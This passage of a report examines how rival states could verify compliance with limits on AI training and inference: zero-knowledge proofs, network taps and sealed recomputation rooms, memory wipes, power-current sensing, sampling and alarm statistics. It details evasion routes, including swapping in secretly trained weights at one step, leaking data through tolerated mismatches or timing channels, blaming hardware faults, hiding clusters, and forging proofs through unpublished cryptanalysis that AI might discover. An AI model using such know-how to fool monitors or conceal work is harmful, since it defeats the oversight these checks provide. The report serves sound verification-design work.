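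zkLLMPoT leaves out the training process altogether. The project commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test sequences, and the project proves how well the committed model predicts them. The cost therefore does not depend on how long the training took. Liang and colleagues estimated the proving times by adding up benchmarks of separate operations on made-up data, and did not time a complete proof of a real model.

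This kind of proof would suit a threshold based on pretraining loss, the measure that OpenAI's chief scientist suggested. The auditor could confirm the loss without seeing the weights, but could not tell whether the project had committed its strongest model or an old checkpoint.

### Rounding and randomness

The systems in the table do exact arithmetic on whole numbers. AI chips use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the order of additions can change the answer. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds down to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

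The check on matrix products can reject a correct product, because C·r and A·(B·r) add the same numbers in different orders and so round differently. Allowing a small tolerance would fix this but would also let a cheat get small errors past the check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the right size of the tolerance as an open problem.

SUMMER and zkLLMPoT avoid the issue by converting the model to whole numbers first, so the proof covers a slightly different computation from the one on the chips. This is acceptable for a single answer, but over 100,000 training steps the small differences would build up, and the weights in the proof would no longer match the weights the project uses.

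Chips also do not always produce the same result when they repeat a calculation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that a model's answers can vary even when the software always picks the likeliest token and the user controls the hardware. One cause is that a chip may add the same numbers in whatever order its parallel processes finish. If a project commits to its results and later repeats a step to prove it, the new values may not match the commitment.

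Developers can force a fixed order, but this slows training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 chips and found that training slowed by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% with sequences of 8,192. For one common way of splitting a layer across neighbouring chips, the available settings for fixing the order cut communication speed by 64% to 89%. The researchers think custom software could avoid most of that loss.

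### A 2026 proposal for frontier pretraining

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set these measurements within a larger proposal, published in June 2026. It covers pretraining of *dense* models, which use all their weights for every token. The project does much of the work during the run, when hashing is cheap, and proves only the parts that the verifier later asks about:

1. Before training, the project commits to the architecture, data, starting weights and compute limit.
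2. It proves one complete training step on examples that the verifier picks at random from the committed data.
3. At every later step, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer and add the hashes to a public chain. A separate device records hashes of the traffic between machines.
4. The verifier picks steps and entries at random. The project reruns those steps and proves that the results match the hashes.
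5. Each proof updates the running total of compute and shows that it is still below the limit.

The hashes form a *Merkle tree*. The software hashes the data in small pieces, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. That last hash commits the project to everything below it. The project needs only about 30 other hashes to prove that one value among a billion belongs to the tree.

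The proposal handles rounding by encoding the chip's own rounding rules in the proof, which takes about 90 small equations for each multiplication and addition. This rules out the random-vector shortcut, so the verifier instead fully checks a few thousand random entries of each matrix.

Most of the published figures are targets. The costs below are for a model with 405 billion weights and a $100 million training budget.

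| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from a fixed order of arithmetic | 1.6% to 8.2% | Measured, but on a model with 7 billion weights |
| Slowdown from hashing | 0.5% to 1.5% | Estimate for optimised software. A simpler version adds 1.6% to 3.3% |
| Proof of one whole step | 7 hours on 1,024 chips, about $14,000 | Calculation from an assumed proving speed |
| All proofs in a typical audit | $326,000 | Calculation for a chosen mix of checks |
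| Size of the combined proof | 200 KB | Design target |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About three years | Forecast |

Baker's 2025 study of verification had estimated that proving training would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself. The new proposal is far cheaper, mainly because the project proves only a small part of the run. Proving all 100,000 steps at $14,000 each would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget.

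Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that no one has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a full language model in a chip's own arithmetic. Their first goal is to produce one for a million weights, and they say that failure would mean redesigning the protocol. The proposal also does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training runs across several data centres, or models that activate only some of their weights for each token. Many frontier projects use at least one of these.

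Silent hardware errors are another difficulty. They occur perhaps once every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, so a run of 10 million chip-hours would contain between 100 and 1,000 of them. One such error could make a compliant project fail a check, and a cheating project could blame its failures on hardware errors.

### FlashProve and proofs of inference

Proofs of inference have advanced faster because they omit the gradients and the weights do not change. In *zkGPT* (2025), Qu, Sun and colleagues took under 25 seconds to prove that an answer came from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that works on a far larger model. The provider commits to a model once and then proves that a given response came from it. Anthropic says such proofs could also help verify compliance with rules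 on the pace of AI development.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second, and that a proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Proving took about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary inference overall, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

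This is a large improvement on the usual computing overhead of such proofs, which *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts at 1,000 times or more. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, because the verifier checks only a few random paths through the model's calculations. But it is not zero-knowledge. Each check reveals some of the model's internal values, so a project would need less computing but give up more confidentiality.

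A project that had promised to run only permitted models could use FlashProve to provide evidence that it was keeping that promise. Proving every answer would need at least 72 times as many chips. If the project committed to all its answers and proved one in a thousand, chosen by the verifier, the extra work would be about 7% to 9%. The proofs would show that the sampled answers came from a permitted model, but not that the chips did nothing else in between.

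Projects may adopt these tools for their own reasons. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable, and as commercially useful because it also protects a developer against tampering by insiders. If a company already produced this evidence for its customers, a rival could ask for the same evidence.

The method does not transfer easily to training. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. In training, the weights change at every step. Making 100,000 new commitments at that speed would take the same machine more than seven years, not counting the time needed to prove the arithmetic.

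FlashProve's software also protects the verifier more thoroughly than it protects the project. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, and to build one of the two verifiers. The prover, which handles the secret weights, has no such guarantee and needs an ordinary audit. A bug there could not make the Lean verifier accept a false statement, but it might leak secrets. Anthropic also does not promise that the published paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) therefore calls the release "intermediate progress".

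### What an 80-fold overhead would mean

If researchers could prove training at the 80-fold overhead that FlashProve achieves for inference, proving a run of 10^26 FLOP would take another 8 × 10^27 FLOP. The cluster of 20,000 chips in the earlier example, which completes the run in 145 days, would need about 32 years to prove it.

For proof generation to keep pace with training, the project would need 1.6 million more chips, which a rival would find alarming in itself. Those chips could train 80 more models of the same size, so the project would also have to show that it was using them only to generate proofs.

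Proving a random 1% of steps would cut the extra work to 8 × 10^25 FLOP, a little less than the training run itself used. Proving 0.1% would take about 12 days on the original cluster.

The evidence would be weaker, however. A verifier that checked 1,000 steps out of 100,000 would almost certainly catch a project that had falsified one step in every hundred. But a project might need to falsify only one step. It could train a stronger model in secret, swap in those weights at step 60,000 and continue normally from there. A 1% sample would miss that step 99% of the time, whereas a recursive proof of the whole run would fail verification.

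The project might close much of this gap by also proving, for every step, that no weight moved further than the declared settings allow. Training normally changes each weight very little in one step, so swapping in a different model would then take many false steps, and a small sample of steps would probably include one. This check would need less computation than proving the whole step, because it uses each weight only once per step rather than for every token in the batch.

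### If the cryptography breaks

The random checks do not rest on any unproved assumption. The 2/p chance in the sum-check example holds even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, as long as the opponent cannot change the hidden numbers after committing to them. The commitments are the weak point, because they depend on problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, such as finding two files with the same hash.

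AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in cryptography. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, discusses two attacks that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found, one on the digital signature scheme HAWK and one on a deliberately weakened version of the AES encryption standard. Neither attack breaks the commitments described here.

A rival has particular reason to worry about forged proofs, because the project under inspection builds advanced AI and so may be the first to discover how to forge one. The project would also have every reason to keep that discovery secret. A Chinese verifier that has seen an American company's AI find new attacks cannot rule out that an American project's proof relies on an unpublished attack.

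The damage from a break depends on the type of commitment. Liang and colleagues use *Pedersen commitments*, whose security relies on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. In simplified form, a Pedersen commitment to a secret m fixes the value of m + xr modulo a prime, where r is a random number the project chose and x is a number nobody knows.

Suppose the prime is 101, m is 7, r is 5 and x is 10, so the total, m + rx, is 57. A project that discovered x could cheat by claiming that m was 17 and r was 4, because 17 + 4 × 10 is also 57. But a rival that discovered x would learn only the total, which is consistent with every possible m, so m would stay secret.

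No commitment can unconditionally protect both the prover and the verifier. If it is consistent with every possible secret, a prover with enough computing power can open it to any of them. If it is consistent with only one, a verifier with enough computing power can find out which.

| What fails | Could the project forge new proofs? | Could a rival extract secrets from old ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithms, under Pedersen commitments | Yes | No, if random numbers also mask every other message in the proof |
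| Resistance of a hash to collisions | Yes, by preparing two files with one hash | No |
| Secrecy of a hashed value | Not by itself | Perhaps, for short items that the rival can guess |
| Unpredictability of the hash in the Fiat–Shamir method | Yes, unless the verifier makes its own random choices | No |
| Encryption of the project's stored records | No | Yes, if the rival has copied the files |

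A 64-character hash cannot reveal a whole model, because it is too short to hold 200 gigabytes of weights. Proofs are longer, so their size limits leaks less. About 11,000 proofs of FlashProve's size would take up 200 gigabytes, and if their masking depended on an assumption that later failed, a large archive of them might reveal a lot about the weights.

Secrecy has to last longer than soundness. A rival only needs to know that nobody could have forged a proof at the time the rival accepted it, but the project's secrets may stay valuable for years, and the rival can store every message until better attacks arrive. A project should therefore prefer commitments and proofs whose secrecy does not depend on any computational assumption, even though their soundness then does.

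The computation that proofs require pushes designers towards less-tested assumptions. In the frontier proposal, one operation of the widely used SHA-256 hash takes about 7,500 equations inside a proof, compared with about 75 for Poseidon, a newer hash designed for this purpose. The proposal uses Poseidon inside the chips and keeps SHA-256 for network traffic. Bontekoe and colleagues avoided hashes like Poseidon when turning their protocol into a stand-alone proof, but they have shown results only for a very small network.

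A wary verifier could ask for two proofs of the same statement that rest on unrelated assumptions, and accept only if both are valid. To cheat, the project would have to break both. But a rival could learn something from a flaw in the secrecy of either proof, so the project should agree only if the secrecy of both is permanent.

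## Recomputation, network taps and physical sensors

A verifier with access to everything could repeat the work and compare the results, so it would not need a cryptographic proof. Recomputing an answer takes about as much computing as producing it did, whereas generating a FlashProve proof takes about 72 times as much. The verifier also does not have to trust anything the project's chips sign. But whoever repeats the work needs the weights, code and data, so researchers have focused on where the work is repeated and what can leave the room afterwards.

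Naci Cankaya of MIRI set out one such design in the working draft *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. The design assumes the worst case, in which both sides are states with the world's best hackers and each colludes with all its own companies.

### Copying the traffic

Cankaya would divide a data centre into closed units, each connected to the outside only by a few optical cables. For inference, a unit might hold a few hundred AI chips. On each cable, a *splitter* diverts part of the light into a second fibre. The simplest splitters are fused strands of glass, with no electronics that could hide anything, so inspectors from both sides can check them under a microscope.

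The second fibre leads to a *network tap*, a device that receives a copy of the traffic. Taps are common outside AI. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt exchange network.

Suppose a customer sends a question to a model inside one of these units:

1. The question goes in and the answer comes out along the cable, mixed with the unit's other traffic. The tap receives a copy of it all.
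2. The tap hashes the traffic in small batches and sends out only the hashes. Its circuits are fixed, so nobody can reprogram it, and it does not interpret the content.
3. The verifier stores the hashes. Another splitter gives the project the same hashes, which it recomputes from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap sent nothing else.
4. The project keeps the traffic, or enough information to regenerate it, along with a *manifest* that matches hashes to jobs.

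Because the tap makes the hashes, the project cannot later alter the recorded traffic or pretend that part of it never existed. Unlike in Shavit's design, the verifier does not have to trust software on the project's chips, because the verifier supplied the taps.

The project has reason to distrust those taps, because they could carry hidden messages in the timing of their signals or in slight variations of the light. The project's own equipment therefore receives the hashes and retransmits them as a new light signal at randomised times. The verifier does not trust that equipment either, so another splitter sends a copy of the outgoing signal back to the verifier's device, which checks that the hashes are unchanged.

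### Inside the sealed cluster

At any later time, the verifier can pick some of the hashes at random. It sends its choices over a one-way optical link to a sealed room in the project's data centre. The project must then supply the matching traffic and anything else needed to repeat the job. For an answer to a customer, that means the question, the answer, the model's weights and the software. For a training step, it also means the training data and training code.

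The room holds at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. The clusters come from different supply chains and share as little design as possible, so that a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Each cluster receives the same inputs, checks them against the hashes, reruns the job and determines whether it was allowed. If the three findings match, the result goes to both sides at the same time. For a permitted job, the result might be only the hashes the verifier asked about.

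The verifier's cluster handles the project's most valuable secrets, but every intended output passes through a splitter, where the project can read it. Guards, sensors and shielding protect against leaks through unintended routes, such as radio signals and power lines.

Cankaya thinks keeping such hidden channels below kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, the 200 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example would take 51 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would leak in a quarter of a second and a 10-kilobyte description of a training method in 80 seconds. The sealed room therefore needs much stricter protection than the main servers, but it may be as small as three racks.

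Rerunning a large model also takes fast AI chips, which the verifier may be unable to make itself. Cankaya proposes using an untrusted chip but withholding the project's claimed result from it, so that a rigged chip cannot fake a match. A small device that the verifier does trust sends the inputs to the fast chip and compares its output with the claimed result.

If the project cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the recomputed result differs from the recorded one, or the three clusters disagree, the two sides must investigate, because the cause could be a false claim, a fault or a rigged machine. The verifier could trigger a disagreement on purpose to leak one bit, so the parties would agree in advance on how many disagreements to tolerate.

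Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy, but these are requirements rather than estimates. One missing part is a fixed-circuit filter that removes hidden messages from network traffic. The most advanced existing version runs on a programmable switch, which a rival might tamper with.

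### How many checks are enough

The sealed cluster can be small because it repeats only a random sample of the work. Suppose a fraction f of the records are false. One random check misses them with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05.

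| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% is false | Chance of detection if 0.1% is false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 300 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million. Fewer may be enough for deterrence. In the earlier transparency window example, a 37.5% chance of being caught was enough to make cheating unattractive, and at f = 1%, 47 checks give that chance.

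The size of the fleet still matters, because the same fraction of a larger fleet can do more harm. One per cent of 100,000 chips is 1,000 chips, which would need nearly eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP at the speed used earlier. One per cent of a million chips is 10,000, which would need about 290 days. To limit the larger fleet to 1,000 cheating chips with the same confidence, the verifier would need about 3,000 checks.

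The formula also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If a check exposes a false record only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance, rather than 95%, of catching cheating in 1% of records.

The records must also cover similar amounts of work. Suppose a project declares a million small jobs and one huge job that uses 1% of its compute. If the verifier picks 300 jobs at random, the chance that it picks the huge one is only 0.03%. The verifier should instead make each job's chance of being picked proportional to the compute it used, or cut the work into pieces of equal size.

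### When honest results differ

Recomputation works best if an honest job gives exactly the same result twice, but the rounding differences that complicate zero-knowledge proofs can prevent this. In a language model, a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words comes next, and the rest of the answer may then change too. If this happened once in every 1,000 tokens on average, only 37% of honest 1,000-token answers would match exactly on a second run.

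A verifier could accept near matches. Cankaya points to DiFR, a statistical method from 2025 that runs the recorded answer back through the model instead of generating a new one. The verifier can then judge each token given the tokens recorded before it, so one differing token does not affect the rest of the comparison. DiFR can also show whether the project ran the model at a lower precision than it declared.

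But any tolerance lets a cheat leak some data. If the verifier allows one mismatched token in every 1,000, and each can carry one bit, a cheat could smuggle out 125 kilobytes a day from a cluster that produces a billion tokens a day. That is tiny compared with the weights, but enough for a few pages of research notes.

*Verde* (2025) describes software that fixes the order of arithmetic so that different chips give identical results. It achieved this with 32-bit numbers on several types of Nvidia chip. When computers disagree about a long calculation, the method narrows the dispute to a single step and then to a single operation, which a referee repeats to settle it. If the parties halve the range of steps each time, they need at most 17 comparisons to find the first disputed step out of 100,000.

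Fixing the order slowed training by less than 10% in a single-server test by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, and Thinking Machines Lab has reported a slowdown of about 5% in its own training runs.

Cankaya instead proposes letting the chips add numbers in their normal order and recording what it was. This works as long as the order doesn't depend on when parallel processes happen to finish. The project records the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among the chips, and how many requests each chip handled together. Only this last item changes from moment to moment during inference. An emulator can then reproduce the original rounding on a different processor. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion weights, but has not optimised the emulator for speed.

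### Work that leaves no traffic

A network tap records only the data that crosses the cable. If chips train a model without sending data over that cable, the verifier has nothing to sample until the project tries to move the trained model.

The verifier can look for such work by comparing the recorded jobs with what the hardware could have done. If a unit could produce a million tokens an hour and its records account for 600,000, the verifier needs an explanation for the other 40%. There is often an innocent one, because inference rarely uses all of a chip's arithmetic capacity, so this comparison leaves a lot of doubt.

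Another approach is to make training impractical on chips that are supposed to do only inference. Chips in a training run constantly exchange updates, while the text that goes in and out during inference needs very little bandwidth. Suppose the verifier limits each rack to 10 megabytes per second. Sending one full update for a model with 100 billion weights would then take more than five hours, and 100,000 updates would take 63 years. Some newer training methods exchange far less data, but there is little evidence of how well they work at frontier scale.

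The verifier could also require regular *memory wipes*. It fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for the contents of random locations and times the replies. A machine that has secretly kept other data cannot answer correctly in time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping memory every few minutes, which would erase new checkpoints before the project could finish uploading them. According to the paper, this measure alone would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and working around it would take at least a year unless AI greatly sped up the research.

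No known demonstration comes close to that pace. Cankaya estimates that wiping a whole unit's working memory would take tens of minutes, and wiping its solid-state drives would take several hours. In a first test by the engineering company Amodo, a full wipe of one rack took about a day and left more than 100 terabytes of flash storage unwiped. Keeping drives out of the racks would avoid most of that delay.

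### Measuring the supply current

Chips draw power even when they send no data over the network. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether the current flowing into an AI chip reveals what kind of work the chip is doing. Kimpson used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and measures changes in current without touching the wire.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current during idling, inference and training. A statistical model learned the pattern of the permitted work (idling and inference) and flagged anything that did not fit. It needed no examples of training or cheating, so the verifier would not have to guess how a project might try to hide a training run.

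The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

These are strong results for a sensor that needs no cooperation from the chip, but the alarm rate is a problem at scale. On 100,000 chips, one alarm every 8.8 hours per chip would mean more than 11,000 an hour. The rate is also very uncertain, because a single alarm in 8.8 hours is consistent with anything from one every hour and a half to one every two weeks. The verifier could not make an accusation after every alarm, but it could recompute more of the work from chips that set off alarms unusually often.

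The method also depends on an honest reference recording of permitted work. An incomplete recording is easy to notice. When Kimpson left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. A corrupt recording is more dangerous because the verifier may get no warning. If the project trains a model while the verifier is making the recording, the monitor may treat training as normal and later miss hidden training, without raising any alarm on declared work.

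Taps could help here by letting the verifier record the traffic during the reference period and recompute a larger sample of it than usual. Someone would still have to make sure that the chips did no silent training during that period, perhaps by wiping their memory before and after.

### How the methods compare

The sampling formula also makes zero-knowledge proofs more practical for inference. Cankaya's example is zkLLM, an older system that needed 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, one could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the fleet's inference that day was false. Cankaya extrapolates that the same assurance would take about 1,000 chips for a model 100 times larger.

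Proofs of this kind could eventually replace the sealed room. That would be a big improvement for the project, because the verifier's machines would never handle the project's secrets.

| Method | What the parties must trust | What it reveals | Overhead | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The chip's maker, and protection that the chip's owner cannot defeat | Hashes of software, or signed counts of work | About 3% to encrypt the links between neighbouring chips, by calculation | On sale, but not secure against a state that owns the chips |
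| Zero-knowledge proofs | The cryptography and the software | The truth of the statement, and perhaps the model's rough size | About 72 times ordinary inference for each proved answer | Prototype for inference. About three years to a proof of concept for training |
| Taps and a sealed cluster | Each side's own computers, the optical parts and the guards | Hashes and verdicts, though sampled secrets enter the sealed room | Target of less than 10% of hardware cost | A design, with only some parts tested |
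| Bandwidth limits and memory wipes | The cabling and the verifier's timing equipment | Very little | From tens of minutes to a day of lost time per wipe | Early tests |
| Supply-current sensing | The sensors and the reference recording | When chips are busy, and roughly what they are doing | One sensor per chip, with no extra computation on it | Laboratory test |

The sealed cluster relies more on guards and less on the chip maker than attestation does. This suits a Chinese verifier that distrusts Nvidia, or an American one that distrusts Huawei. It is less attractive to a project that already struggles to keep spies out of its buildings.

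Methods built on commercially available technology may still fail to satisfy a rival. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use. Fifteen build on technology that companies already run in production, but none was rated adequate against a highly capable state that operates the models itself.

### Inference only, or training as well

Researchers disagree about whether to build these tools mainly for inference or also for training. *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, recommends starting with inference and adding verified training later. Amodo, which is also testing network taps, similarly emphasizes inference. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says it would be worth proving, for example, that certain compute is "only being used for inference and not training".

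The engineering case for starting with inference is strong because the weights stay fixed, each job is small, and the verifier can compare the model with an agreed list. A sample brings weights and customers' conversations into the sealed room, but no training data or methods. The verifier learns which listed models the project runs and roughly how busy they are. The project can keep earning money from its existing models during a pause in training, instead of shutting down as David (in Somerville) expects if a treaty comes before the tools are ready.

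The checks don't have to be perfect, either. *AI 2040*'s most optimistic estimate is that unmonitored chips could fall to 0.1% of the world's compute. In that case, slowing a cheater's training on the monitored chips by a factor of much more than 1,000 would achieve little, because the cheater could train faster on the unmonitored ones.

Lui sees some use in this work but warns against staking most of the field's technical and political effort on it. If an inference-only system is all that is ready when governments negotiate, they may have to either ban training on monitored chips or leave it unverified. Such a system would also be of limited use for the cap on research compute that Lifland favours, because much of that research consists of small training runs.

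Checking training is harder. The closed unit may have to be as large as the whole training cluster. Otherwise, the taps must copy traffic from the much faster links on which chips exchange updates, and Amodo is still investigating whether splitters work at those speeds. The sealed room would also receive the training data, the code and the unfinished weights, which are most of what a competitor would want to steal.

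Recomputing 300 of the 100,000 training steps takes 0.3% of the original compute, so about 60 chips could keep pace with the 20,000-chip cluster described earlier. Each of the three parties would need its own 60 chips. As with sampled proofs, this check would probably miss a single false step.

Storage is a bigger burden, because the cluster can't repeat a step without the weights from just before it. Saving 200 gigabytes at each of 100,000 steps would take 20 petabytes. Saving only every tenth step would cut this to 2 petabytes, but checking a random step would then mean rerunning five or six steps on average, so each party would need about 330 chips instead of 60. A real run would also have to save other data that the training software carries from step to step. A project that wants to keep training under an agreement should therefore decide early which checkpoints and settings to keep.

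## When a valid proof does not prevent sabotage

Suppose a project has kept all these records. In July 2027 it sends its rival a proof that no training run on its 100,000 declared chips used more than 10^26 FLOP between January and June. The rival checks the proof on its own computers and finds nothing wrong. The rival's leaders may still have sensible reasons to go ahead with the sabotage they have been planning.

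### Chips that nobody declared

The proof covers only the chips on the project's list. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that outsiders can determine which companies own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced. They could probably trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. At the speed in the earlier example, a million chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in three days. Nobody is likely to have them all in one place, but a hidden cluster of 100,000 would take only 29 days. The paper describes a site of that size as difficult to conceal but does not rule it out.

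*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares places to hide a large AI cluster. The sea would hide it well once it was running, but large training runs need a lot of hands-on repair, which is very hard underwater. Repairs are easier in a mine. An ordinary industrial building is simpler still, because deliveries and staff attract no attention there. A project could also rent chips in a country that hasn't signed the treaty.

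Baker points out that a cheat will choose the route with the lowest risk of detection. Suppose that proofs would expose 99% of forbidden runs on declared chips, but searches would find only 30% of hidden clusters. A well-informed cheat would use a hidden cluster, so the real detection rate is 30%. That is below the 42% that an inspection had to reach in the earlier sabotage example before a clean result would deter an attack. Better cryptography can't close that gap, because it doesn't improve the search for hidden clusters.

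Baker's six layers each include some way of looking for hidden chips:

| Layer | How it could deal with hidden clusters | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips refuse to run forbidden work | Some features on sale, but probably not robust. Owners might have to replace millions of chips |
| Network taps | Inspectors follow chips from factory to destruction | The strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
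| Analogue sensors | Sealed servers refuse to run forbidden work | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report secret sites | Ready to set up, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Staff contradict one another or let something slip | Simple and already used elsewhere |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use, with uncertain results |

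The taps and sensors cannot find a hidden cluster themselves, so Baker pairs them with other measures, and the two pairings could be swapped.

Tracking chips from the factory works well for chips that have been recorded. If a state diverted 100,000 of the 15.7 million traceable chips, inspectors who tried to find 470 chips chosen at random would have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one was missing. But they can't sample chips that were never recorded, and there will be more of these the longer governments wait to start an inventory.

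The human layers don't depend on a list. Baker counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 30 people it would be 26%, and a state would pick those 30 for their loyalty. Baker also expects automation to reduce the number of people a secret project needs.

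AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that inspectors could make an unapproved run extremely difficult to hide by working alongside staff, questioning them and examining the hardware. That is plausible at sites they can enter, but they would first have to know about those sites.

These searches need not expose much of a compliant project's work. Baker considers records of who owns chips less sensitive than records of how they are used, because ownership records contain no weights or methods. A rival could use ownership records to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. Interviewers can keep to a short list of agreed questions. For a cluster too secret to monitor, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial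 Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the owner switch it off and inspectors keep checking that it stays off. The project loses the use of the chips but does not have to explain what they were for.

A compliant project therefore benefits if its rival's intelligence services are good at finding hidden clusters, because their failure to find one then reassures the rival. If the services are poor at this, the project cannot provide that reassurance itself, however many proofs it sends.

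### Why most alarms may be false

Monitoring also produces alarms, and a rival that has accepted a proof may receive one the next day. How seriously it should take the alarm depends on how common violations are. Let v be the probability of a violation before the alarm, s the chance that a violation sets off the alarm, and f the chance that compliant work does. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a violation after an alarm:

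sv / (sv + f(1 − v))

Suppose one project in 1,000 violates the agreement in a given month, and the monitor catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant projects. Out of 100,000 monthly checks, 100 involve a violation, and 99 of those set off the alarm. The other 99,900 produce 999 false alarms. So 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are genuine. That is below the earlier cutoff of 0.2, so the rival should not attack on that evidence.

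A second test with the same accuracy would raise the probability to 91%, provided its errors are independent of the first test's. If both tests rely on the same faulty recording of permitted work, the second adds almost nothing.

The same alarm is much worse for a project that the rival already distrusts. If the rival starts at v = 0.1, one alarm raises that probability to 92%. A project should therefore try to build a record of compliance before its first alarm, because lowering v also protects it against the monitor's mistakes.

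At the rough rate Kimpson measured, a cluster of 100,000 chips monitored separately would set off about 11,000 false alarms an hour, or 190 a minute. Pooling the alarms would help a great deal. If the false alarms are independent, the total will rarely be far from 190 a minute, whereas a secret run on 20,000 chips would set off thousands within the same minute. The verifier could ignore single alarms and investigate only when, say, 1,000 chips raised one together. But a software update could also trigger an investigation by changing the power use of every chip at once, so a project would be wise to announce its updates in advance.

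Kimpson treats an alarm as a reason to investigate, much as nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly. An alarm shows that a chip was doing something the project had not declared, but that activity may not have been training. In the tests, ordinary non-AI computing kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time.

### Agreed steps between an alarm and an attack

An honest project will have anomalies, so it needs an agreement about what happens next. Baker lists responses in rising order of severity:

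1. The verifier asks for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
2. It investigates the suspicious site more closely, for example by checking a larger random sample.
3. It demands more intrusive access. The project's own staff might examine the records first, and the verifier's inspectors only if doubts remain.
4. It demands that some or all of the project's chips stop while the investigation continues.
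5. It imposes a partial penalty, so that a cheat cannot build up a large violation out of many ambiguous ones.

Each step reveals more about the project than the one before. A request for clarification might reveal a maintenance schedule, while the third step could expose code. A hostile verifier could therefore raise false alarms to learn secrets. The parties can limit this by agreeing how many times a year the verifier may go beyond the second step, and by requiring it to show the evidence for the alarm.

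Cheats can also exploit the procedure by blaming every discrepancy on faulty equipment. A trial period would show how many faults to expect. If equipment that has not been tampered with produces ten faults a month on average, and the faults are independent, the chance of 25 or more in a month is about 1 in 21,000. The project could then blame faulty equipment for a few discrepancies but not for a sudden surge.

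The agreement also needs a deadline, and a promise from the rival not to attack before then. Without a deadline, a cheating project could keep answering questions until its training run had finished. If the deadline is too early, an honest project may not have time to find out what went wrong.

### How long the rival has to respond

A proof for January to June does not show what the project did in July. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two countries to estimate how long each has to respond if the other secretly resumes work. In the model, a country that starts six months behind and cheats from the first day would need 12 months to catch up. It takes longer than six because 81% of its earlier progress came from the leader's ideas, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes.

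In the model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause and compute doubles every six months, so a country that cheats later can move faster. The visible gap between the two stays the same, but the other country has less time to respond.

Cheating must also be a bad bet. In Gan's example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, an open race at 1.0, and a secret advance that goes unanswered at 3.2. If the other side detects the advance in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. Let m be the average rate of detection per month and w the number of months available. The chance that a cheat escapes is e^(−mw), so restraint is at least as good as cheating when:

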